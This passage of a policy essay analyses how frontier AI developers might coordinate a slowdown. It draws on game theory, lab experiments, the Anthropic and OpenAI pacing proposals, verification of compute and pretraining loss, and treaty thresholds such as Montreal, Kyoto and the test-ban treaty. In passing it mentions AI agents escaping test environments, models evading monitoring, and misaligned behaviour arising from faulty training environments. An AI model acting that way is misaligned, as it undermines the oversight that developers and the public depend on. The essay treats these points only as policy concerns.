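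Groups can also grow without an experimenter scheduling their growth. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players of a similar game could leave their groups or merge them, and larger groups could earn more. Small groups first established a norm of maximum effort, and players who had doubted it at first later adopted it. Most communities ended up with large, efficient groups.

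Both experiments used a game in which cooperation is easier than it may be in the AI race. Weber's game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects everyone else to choose 7 earns the most by choosing 7 too and gains nothing from free riding. Weber's future members also sat idle on a fixed payment until they joined. The founders could take their time because nobody outside the group could hurt them, whereas AI developers outside a safety club would go on training models.

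### Benefits that outsiders would miss

If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a good example won't be enough to attract other developers to the club, so the club will have to change what they gain by joining. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how countries might do this for climate change. He defines a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something they value. A club needs a benefit worth sharing, terms that leave each member better off, a way to exclude or penalise non-members without much burden on members, and a membership that nobody wants to leave.

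Members of his proposed climate club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculated how joining would affect the United States if every other high-income country joined at a carbon price of $25 per ton. Without a tariff, joining would leave the country $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off, partly because it would escape the tariff and partly because it would gain from imposing it on others.

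In simulations with 15 regions, no region joined a climate club that had no tariff on non-members. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff couldn't bring in every region, and with mid-range tariffs so many stayed out that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than when the club aimed for $50. A few AI developers that set very demanding terms could run into the same problem.

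Nordhaus also examined small groups that form without penalties. In a simple model with ten identical countries, the stable result is five separate pairs, and the average carbon price is only a fifth of the efficient level. The club he proposes differs because its designers choose terms that will attract many members. He left open whether a few countries might start it and invite the others.

AI developers can't impose tariffs, so they would have to penalise outsiders by withholding something, and security findings are an obvious candidate. A member might learn early about a new way to steal model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) or a trick that AI agents use to escape their test environment. But members would suffer too if an outsider lost control of a model because nobody had warned it. Nordhaus's tariff doesn't have this drawback, because the countries that impose it gain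 from it. A sensible club would probably send urgent warnings to everyone and keep less urgent help, such as detailed test methods or engineers to install defences, for its members.

Access to audits raises a similar difficulty. If SAFA accredits auditors as planned, business customers or insurers might prefer developers that those auditors had checked. But the developers outside the club may need checking most. The club could let anyone buy an audit but reserve its certificate for companies that also accept its limits. The certificate's appeal to outsiders would then depend on how much their customers cared about it.

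Shared computing power or data would be a stronger but more dangerous attraction. Kapelko proposes an independent matchmaker that would arrange sharing between laboratories, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Laboratories that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals. Kapelko acknowledges that sharing speeds up the race and increases expected damage unless the fee makes up for it, and that the threat of exclusion is weak until enough laboratories take part.

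None of these benefits looks likely to persuade a company with enormous computing bills to slow its research. They might persuade it to accept audits or report incidents, which are much less demanding. Governments could offer more, such as protection from some lawsuits, but the club would then depend on governments as well as its founders.

### Could outsiders take the lead?

The most obvious objection is that an outsider will overtake the members when they slow down. Olson described a similar problem among firms that restrict output to raise prices. A firm that stays out can expand and take the gains, so such groups often need every firm to take part. He called these groups *exclusive* and contrasted them with *inclusive* groups, in which outsiders can benefit without taking much from the members. The same firms can form an exclusive group for one purpose and an inclusive group for another.

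AI developers lose little if an outsider benefits from the test methods or incident reports they share. But if they slow their research, an outsider can take their customers and their place at the frontier. A small group is therefore much better suited to agreements on testing and reporting than to agreements on slowing research.

Supporters of a small club can reply that the leaders could slow down for a while before anyone caught up. If followers are nine months behind and keep their speed while the leaders cut theirs by half, the gap closes after 18 months. If the leaders slow by only 10 percent, it takes seven and a half years. Olson also noted that one outsider need not ruin an agreement if the outsider's costs rise steeply as it expands, and a shortage of advanced chips might raise an AI developer's costs in this way.

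Nine months is the upper estimate of how far the Chinese developers are behind, however. A rival two months behind would catch up in four months if the leaders worked at half speed. If the founders wanted more than a brief slowdown, they would have to bring in their nearest rivals within months, and Weber's results suggest that expanding a group quickly is risky.

### Would incumbents write rules that suit themselves?

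Critics of Amodei's plan worry more about the club succeeding than failing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could easily meet demanding safety rules. It also questions the independence of the evaluators, including Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but accept that safety talks should go ahead under a suitable structure. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to shut the country out of AI governance.

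Safety rules don't all favour incumbents. An audit that costs $20 million is trivial for a company with revenue of $10 billion but could bankrupt one with revenue of $50 million. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability spares the small company entirely. SAFA's planners appear to intend something similar. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of evaluations and face them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry still fear a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

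Speed limits are harder to classify. The leader gives up the most progress, which fits Olson's remark about the small exploiting the great. But if every company slows by the same proportion, the leader stays in front, and it may welcome that protection while it sells shares.

The benefits that attract outsiders also make the suspicion worse, because the more a company loses by staying out, the more the founders can harm it by turning it away. In Nordhaus's club, any country can escape the tariff by adopting the carbon price. Developers could copy that feature by publishing their entry terms in advance and letting an outside evaluator decide whether an applicant meets them. That would stop the founders from excluding a rival at will, but the rival would still have had no part in writing the terms. It also would not win over Meta, which rejects common oversight in principle and would need some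 other reason to join.

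## The case for binding every frontier developer

A club of two or three leaders would leave Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers free to carry on as before. Supporters of a *common rule*, one limit that binds every frontier developer, think those outsiders could undo most of what the club achieved. Anthropic takes this view of a pause, although it would be one of the club's founders.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

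Anthropic's position appears in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They think the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development while alignment research and social institutions catch up. If developers could verify one another's conduct, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise, and it requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds the means of verification.

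Favaro and Clark accept that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argue that this would change which laboratory leads without starting the wider deliberation they want. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could end up less safe. A meaningful pause would therefore need several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions.

The claim about lone pauses is probably a little too strong, since *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* found that rivals would partly match a slowdown. But Anthropic's own six-week delay seems to have a tiny effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic delayed a training run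 but did not stop its research.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026, four months before the essay, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but the company itself would make that judgment.

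Amodei's view that a pause is undesirable makes it hard to tell what Anthropic would sign. thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei can consistently favour a temporary pause and reject an indefinite one, but a rival deciding whether to make its own conditional offer would want to know his answer.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants broader coverage. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal that includes China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without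 losing the lead, while trying to slow China down. Anthropic considers this kind of one-sided pause weak, but Lifland values it mainly as an opening offer.

### When the least careful developer sets the danger

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the logic behind a rule that binds everyone. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so that dike determines everyone's protection, and anyone who builds higher wastes the extra effort. Hirshleifer called this a *weakest-link* good, in contrast to goods for which everyone's contributions add up and *best-shot* goods, for which only the largest contribution counts.

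Free riding is less tempting with a weakest-link good such as a dike, because a resident who builds a weak section gets flooded too, however well the neighbours build. If AI safety worked like this, a rule that covered everyone might hold without much enforcement, and a rule that left out one careless developer would be almost worthless. Amodei's November warning about a single non-compliant company follows similar reasoning (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

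The comparison with Hirshleifer's island is only approximate. Suppose two careful developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 20 percent chance, all independently. The total risk is about 23 percent. If the two careful developers halve their own risks, the total falls to about 22 percent. If the careless developer halves its risk, the total falls to about 14 percent. Binding the careless developer matters most by far, but the others' efforts also reduce the risk. A careless AI developer may also win the market before a catastrophe occurs, which gives it a reason to skimp on safety that an islander with a low dike lacks.

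### The minimum-effort experiment

Weber's weakest-link game came from an earlier experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Their students also chose numbers from 1 to 7, but for higher payoffs. Each earned:

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − $0.10 × (own choice)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any number is stable once the whole group has chosen it, because a student who goes one step higher pays ten cents more and gains nothing, while one who goes one step lower saves ten cents but loses twenty.

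Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds, and after each round learned only their group's lowest choice. In the first round, 31 percent of the students chose 7 and 2 percent chose 1. Within a few rounds, however, the lowest choice in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72 percent of the students were choosing it. When the researchers removed the cost of choosing a high number, nearly everyone chose 7. When they restored the cost, choices fell again.

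The success of pairs depended on shared history as well as size. Most fixed pairs reached 7 and stayed there, while students who met a new partner each round did not settle on any one number.

The payoffs help to explain why larger groups do worse. If each of the other players will choose either 7 or 1, a student earns more on average by choosing 7 than by choosing 1 only when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50 percent. With one partner, the student needs to be just over 50 percent confident in that person. With five others who choose independently, the student needs to be about 87 percent confident in each of them, and with fourteen others, about 95 percent. Ten developers adopting a common rule would therefore need a great deal of trust in one another if each had to commit without knowing whether the others would.

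### Why a condition protects each signer

Unlike the students, developers can make their restraint depend on everyone else's. A student who could choose 7 only if the rest did so would never end up with ten cents. Conditional restraint also helps in the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, where a developer that showed restraint while its rival raced earned 7. If both promise restraint only while the other shows it, and each can quickly see what the other is doing, neither stays in that position for long. Their choice is then mainly between joint restraint, worth 45 to each, and joint racing, worth 25.

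The condition also gives the least willing developer a veto. Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize worth 100, and a proposed limit would preserve their current order. Under the limit, the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning and the follower has a 10 percent chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If they race, the follower's chance rises to 30 percent, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 50 percent.

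| | Leader expects | Follower expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept the limit | 81 | 9 |
| Both race | 35 | 15 |

The follower refuses because it gains 6 by racing, although its refusal leaves the leader 46 worse off. The leader could offer compensation worth between 6 and 46, such as computing power or a share of revenue. But compensating holdouts would give developers who would have signed without compensation a reason to pretend to be reluctant.

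A developer that expects a rival to refuse also risks little by making a conditional promise. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". If five rivals would each accept with probability 0.8, independently, Anthropic would have about a one in three chance of having to keep its word. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of what the company is willing to give up. Money spent on verification systems would be better evidence, because a company pays for them whether or not its rivals sign. Favaro and Clark say that the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm for such questions, will work on these systems with others.

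The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested dropping the condition altogether. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else use it. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, argued that the frontier would then by definition stay where it was. That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The new leader would then have to stop too, so the plan works only as a common rule, accepted in advance by every laboratory that might take the lead.

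### What developers would have to check

Under a conditional pledge, each developer's duty depends on what all the others are doing, so verification is a condition of joining. Favaro and Clark note that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that the inputs to training have many other uses. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that verification can work, but add that such systems took decades to build. They write that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* dismisses the idea as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

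Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* treats the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI as an obstacle to monitoring. Its size may also help inspectors, since a huge data centre is hard to hide. However, inspectors cannot tell from outside whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a successor model.

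In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

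Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
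| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A low loss is good evidence that a model is strong, but a model with a high loss may be strong too.

Developers could also game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could surely still be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text worse and so appear less advanced than it was. They still favour a loss limit as one part of a larger scheme.

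Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry more risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A more basic obstacle to a common limit is that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026), so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights.

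Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger but leave more room for judgement, as Anthropic's findings on research speed illustrate. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models, the company declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. A day earlier it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two findings are compatible, but a rival whose obligations depended on them could reasonably dispute either one.

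Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but the size of a single training run is a poor guide to how capable a model is. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that started at 10²⁶ would have missed them. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulators to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

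Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead to check how a company divides all its computing power. The company would log every job, classify it by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their illustration, pacing cuts the share used for capabilities research from 66 percent to 20. They concede that the basic method couldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If a company could hide 6 percent of its computing power, it could use 26 percent for capabilities research while reporting 20. That may be tolerable in a slowdown, but it would be a serious gap in a complete halt.

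Checks also have to be fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a company that cheated for seven weeks could lower its loss by as much as it used to in a year.

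Rivals might not believe the results anyway. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed internal data at Anthropic and found that it was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Anthropic redacted much of their report. McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup could show others how to go faster. Developers would probably have to accept the word of an evaluator they all trusted, without seeing the evidence.

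The evaluator would sometimes be wrong. If each quarterly audit had a 5 percent chance of accusing an innocent company, six developers would face a 26 percent chance of at least one false accusation in any given quarter, and ten would face 40 percent. Under a strict reading of "I will if all of you do", a single accusation would release everyone. A workable agreement would need to tolerate some small breaches and allow time for an appeal before anyone could resume.

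### How near the frontier is near enough?

No agreement could cover every AI developer in the world, since new ones keep appearing and some would never sign. Anthropic's condition covers only developers "at or near the frontier", though the essay doesn't define "near".

One way to define the frontier is by the length of the slowdown, since only close rivals could overtake the leaders during a short one. Amodei says US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Comparing these gaps with Lifland's estimates of how long various measures would delay the full automation of AI research suggests which developers would need to join.

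| Measure | Median delay | Who could overtake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | About 2 weeks | Only the closest rivals |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Other US frontier developers |
| The long slowdown Lifland wants | Many years | Chinese developers and later entrants |

A mild common rule could therefore leave China out, which removes much of the difficulty. Work from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, gives reason to think that even a stricter rule could. Its *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind today and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If losing that help halved the speed of a follower seven months behind, the follower would need 14 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

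Americans may not find such numbers reassuring. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The same anxiety could lead the leaders to keep demanding that more developers sign.

An agreement might use a capability index to decide which developers count as frontier developers. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a rule covering every developer within seven points of the best model would include those up to about six months behind. A developer could stay outside that range by using its best model only internally, unless evaluators could also test unreleased models.

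Distance from the leader may be the wrong test, however, if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability. At the current pace, a developer 18 months behind today would reach today's frontier in mid-2028, even if every leader had stopped by then. If today's frontier models are already too dangerous in careless hands, that developer belongs in the agreement now, or at least before it reaches that level. A rule that covered everyone above a fixed level would include it in time. But more developers would pass that level each year, and if decisions still required unanimous consent, each would add a veto.

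## The case for commitments that start once enough developers have joined

A participation threshold limits the number of vetoes without restricting the agreement to two or three developers. Early signers don't have to hold back until enough others have joined, and if the threshold is below full membership, one holdout can't stop the others. Countries have long used such rules, and almost all international environmental agreements include one, according to *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015).

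### Why a voluntary group stops growing

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the resource at stake. A simple example with six developers shows why.

Each of the six developers gives up 1 if it shows restraint, and its restraint gives every developer, including itself, 0.4. A developer that acts alone is therefore 0.6 worse off, although its restraint gives the six a combined benefit of 2.4. If s developers sign, each signer gains 0.4s − 1 and each outsider gains 0.4s.

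| Signers | Each signer gains | Each outsider gains | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | – | 8.4 |

The smallest group worth forming has three developers. No member leaves, because the other two would then lose by continuing and would stop too, so the one who left would get nothing instead of 0.2. A fourth developer doesn't join, because it would gain 0.6 inside the group and already gains 1.2 outside. The six developers therefore gain 4.2 in total, half of what they could have gained.

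The stable size depends on the cost and benefit of restraint, not on the number of developers. With ten developers, three would still sign, achieving only 30 percent of the possible gain. Lowering the cost of restraint can reduce the total gain. If the cost fell from 1 to 0.75 with the original number of developers, two signers would be enough to make a group worthwhile, so a third would prefer to stay out, and the total gain would fall from 4.2 to 3.3.

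The example so far leaves out competition. Suppose each signer also loses 0.1 to each outsider, perhaps in lost customers. Three signers would then each have a net loss of 0.1, so the smallest worthwhile group rises to four. A fifth developer would still do better outside. Competition therefore makes the group harder to start, but larger if it starts.

### Making each developer decisive

Now suppose the commitment takes effect only if all six developers sign. A developer can no longer refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint, because its refusal stops the commitment from taking effect. It gets 1.4 if it signs and nothing if it refuses, so it signs. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, described the same mechanism for treaties. A country neither loses nor gains by joining early, but the country whose signature completes the required number brings the whole treaty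 into force.

Everyone's obligations must also lapse, perhaps after a short notice period, if membership later falls below the threshold. If the other five stayed bound after one developer left, the leaver would earn 2.0 instead of 1.4.

However, with a threshold of six, a single refusal can stop the agreement from starting. Suppose restraint costs one developer 3 instead of 1 because it has borrowed heavily to buy chips. It would lose 0.6 by joining, so it refuses and the agreement never starts, although the other five could have gained 1.0 each without it. A developer that doubts the danger could also block the agreement. If it values each act of restraint at only 0.1, it would lose 0.4 by joining, even at the usual cost of 1.

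With a threshold of five, the agreement can still take effect despite one such refusal. But if all six developers have ordinary costs, one of them can stay out and earn 2.0 while the others earn 1.0. The designers have to weigh the risk that the agreement fails against the restraint they give up by letting some developers stay out.

Suppose each developer independently has ordinary costs with probability 0.8, and otherwise has costs too high for it ever to sign. Suppose also that exactly as many developers sign as the threshold requires, because the rest would rather free ride. Each signer's restraint adds 1.4 to the total gain (2.4 minus its cost of 1). The expected gain from a threshold k is then 1.4 × k × the probability that at least k developers have ordinary costs. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a probability of 0.95 that each developer has ordinary costs.

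| Threshold | Gain if it starts | Chance of starting (0.8) | Expected gain (0.8) | Chance of starting (0.95) | Expected gain (0.95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.98 | 4.1 | >0.99 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.90 | 5.0 | >0.99 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 0.97 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 6.2 |

The best threshold is four in the first case and five in the second. Requiring all six is best only if each developer has at least a 97 percent chance of having ordinary costs, and the designers of an AI agreement could hardly be that sure about Meta or xAI.

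Models of treaty negotiations also produce partial agreements. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice let countries choose the participation threshold and found that they settle on one that leaves some countries out. Weikard and colleagues calculate that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that bargaining can still leave at least one country free riding. In a model by Lange and Koeke (2013), negotiators write weaker commitments as ratification becomes less certain, but return to the level they prefer once the uncertainty is large enough.

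Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects when it has a minimum ratification level. One possible reason is that members' unexpected decisions to join or stay out partly cancel out. If each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of signing, a two-thirds threshold is met 90 percent of the time with six developers and 93 percent with twelve.

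### Would willing signers walk away?

A threshold of six works only if the five willing developers would abandon the agreement when the sixth refuses to join. But once it has refused, the five could each gain 1.0 by signing a new agreement without it. If the sixth developer expects them to do so, it will refuse and gain 2.0 by staying out.

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested in an experiment whether people accept this kind of partial agreement. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 points to keep or contribute to a common pool. In one version, each contributed point gave each of the four students 0.4 points, the same benefit as in the example with six developers.

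Before contributing, the students could form an organisation that bound its members to contribute everything. Each student first said whether they wanted to join. Those who did then voted on whether to form the organisation, and it formed only if all of them agreed. It cost its members 2 points in total and had no power over anyone who stayed out.

If nobody contributed, each student kept 20 points. In an organisation of three, each member would earn about 23.3 points and the outsider would earn 44. In an organisation of four, each member would earn 31.5. Students who cared only about their own points in that round should therefore have accepted an organisation of three.

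When three of the four students volunteered, which happened 65 times, they went ahead only 23 percent of the time. When all four volunteered, they went ahead 69 percent of the time overall and 94 percent of the time in the last five rounds. Of the 95 organisations that formed, 79 included everyone. In a second version, where each point paid 0.65 to everyone, groups accepted three-member organisations 37 percent of the time and four-member organisations 91 percent of the time.

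The option of forming an organisation still helped. In the 0.4 version, students contributed an average of 10.6 points a round when they had this option, compared with 5.0 in control groups without it. But because of the refusals, groups repeatedly missed out on an agreement that would have left every member better off.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to a dislike of unfairness. The students may also have been putting pressure on the holdout, since they would meet the same person in the next round. In either case, a threat to walk away was more believable than simple self-interest implies. This strengthens the case for a high participation threshold, but makes it harder for a club of leaders to go ahead while its rivals stay out.

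AI developers may care less about fairness than the students in the experiment did, but they also have a competitive reason to refuse a partial agreement. A developer that stays out could benefit from the members' restraint and also take their customers, whereas the students lost nothing when an outsider profited.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The threat of a catastrophe could make each developer's restraint decisive even without a participation threshold. If developers knew how much restraint would prevent disaster, and that together they were providing only just enough, none would want to do less and risk causing it.

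Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A group could buy only 100 chips at the lower price, so it needed at least 50 of the €1 chips to avoid the loss. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

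The researchers ran four versions with ten groups each. In two versions, the danger threshold (the number of chips needed to prevent the loss) was unknown but lay between 100 and 200. In two versions, the size of the loss was unknown but lay between €10 and €20. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

| What the students knew | Average pledge | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
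| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger threshold and size of loss | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Danger threshold only | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Students pledged slightly more when they didn't know the danger threshold, but then contributed about half of what they had pledged. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. The two groups that knew the threshold and still failed each had one member who contributed far less than pledged.

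The payoffs explain the collapse. If the danger threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, on top of the usual €0.05, so an expensive chip returns €0.20 for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. When the group knows it needs exactly 150 chips and has exactly that many, the last chip is worth more than €15 to its buyer.

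Uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation less when the range of possible thresholds is narrow. With these payoffs, an expensive chip would be worth its price to the buyer if the range were narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, confirmed that cooperation succeeds when the uncertainty is small and fails when it is large. Even an uncertain danger threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

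AI developers are in the same position as the students who didn't know the danger threshold. They disagree about which capabilities would be catastrophic and how close their models are to having them, so fear of catastrophe alone probably won't make them keep their promises. A participation threshold avoids part of this problem because developers choose how many must join and can count the signatures. But they still wouldn't know how much restraint is enough, and the agreement that takes effect could be far too weak.

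### What happened to treaties with thresholds

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after enough countries had joined. UNEP's *Article 16* required at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. The treaty would start on 1 January 1989, or 90 days after the parties met these conditions, whichever was later. The parties met the conditions in time for the 1989 date, and eventually every country joined.

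The threshold only partly explains the Protocol's success. Like Nordhaus's tariff, the Protocol's trade restrictions penalised countries that stayed out. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, they made each country want to join as long as it expected the others to. The threshold gave countries some assurance that others would join, and the trade restrictions then gave latecomers a reason to follow. An AI agreement with a participation threshold but no benefits reserved for members would lack that incentive for latecomers.

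The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries that together produced more than 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Getting 55 parties was easy. But the United States, which produced about 36 percent of those emissions, withdrew its support in 2001. The remaining developed countries could then reach 55 percent only with Russia, which produced 17 percent (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*). By late 2004, 124 countries had ratified the treaty, but it still couldn't take effect (*Russia ratifies Kyoto Protocol*, 2004). Russia's ratification that November started a 90-day waiting period, and the treaty became binding on 128 parties in February 2005 (Scoop, *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05*, 2004).

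Russia gained a veto over the treaty because another large emitter left, not by design. The treaty eventually took effect, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged its emission limits too generous and argued that a successor would have to enforce both participation and compliance.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the most demanding threshold of the three. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). The listed states had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. By mid-November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 (Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*).

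Of the nine states whose ratifications are missing, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. Even if each of the 44 states had independently been 95 percent likely to ratify, the chance that all would ratify would have been only about 10 percent.

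Still, the treaty has had some effect without coming into force. Its organisation runs a worldwide monitoring system, and countries have largely observed an informal ban on testing. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Other nuclear powers may have had their own reasons to stop testing, so it is unclear how much the treaty contributed.

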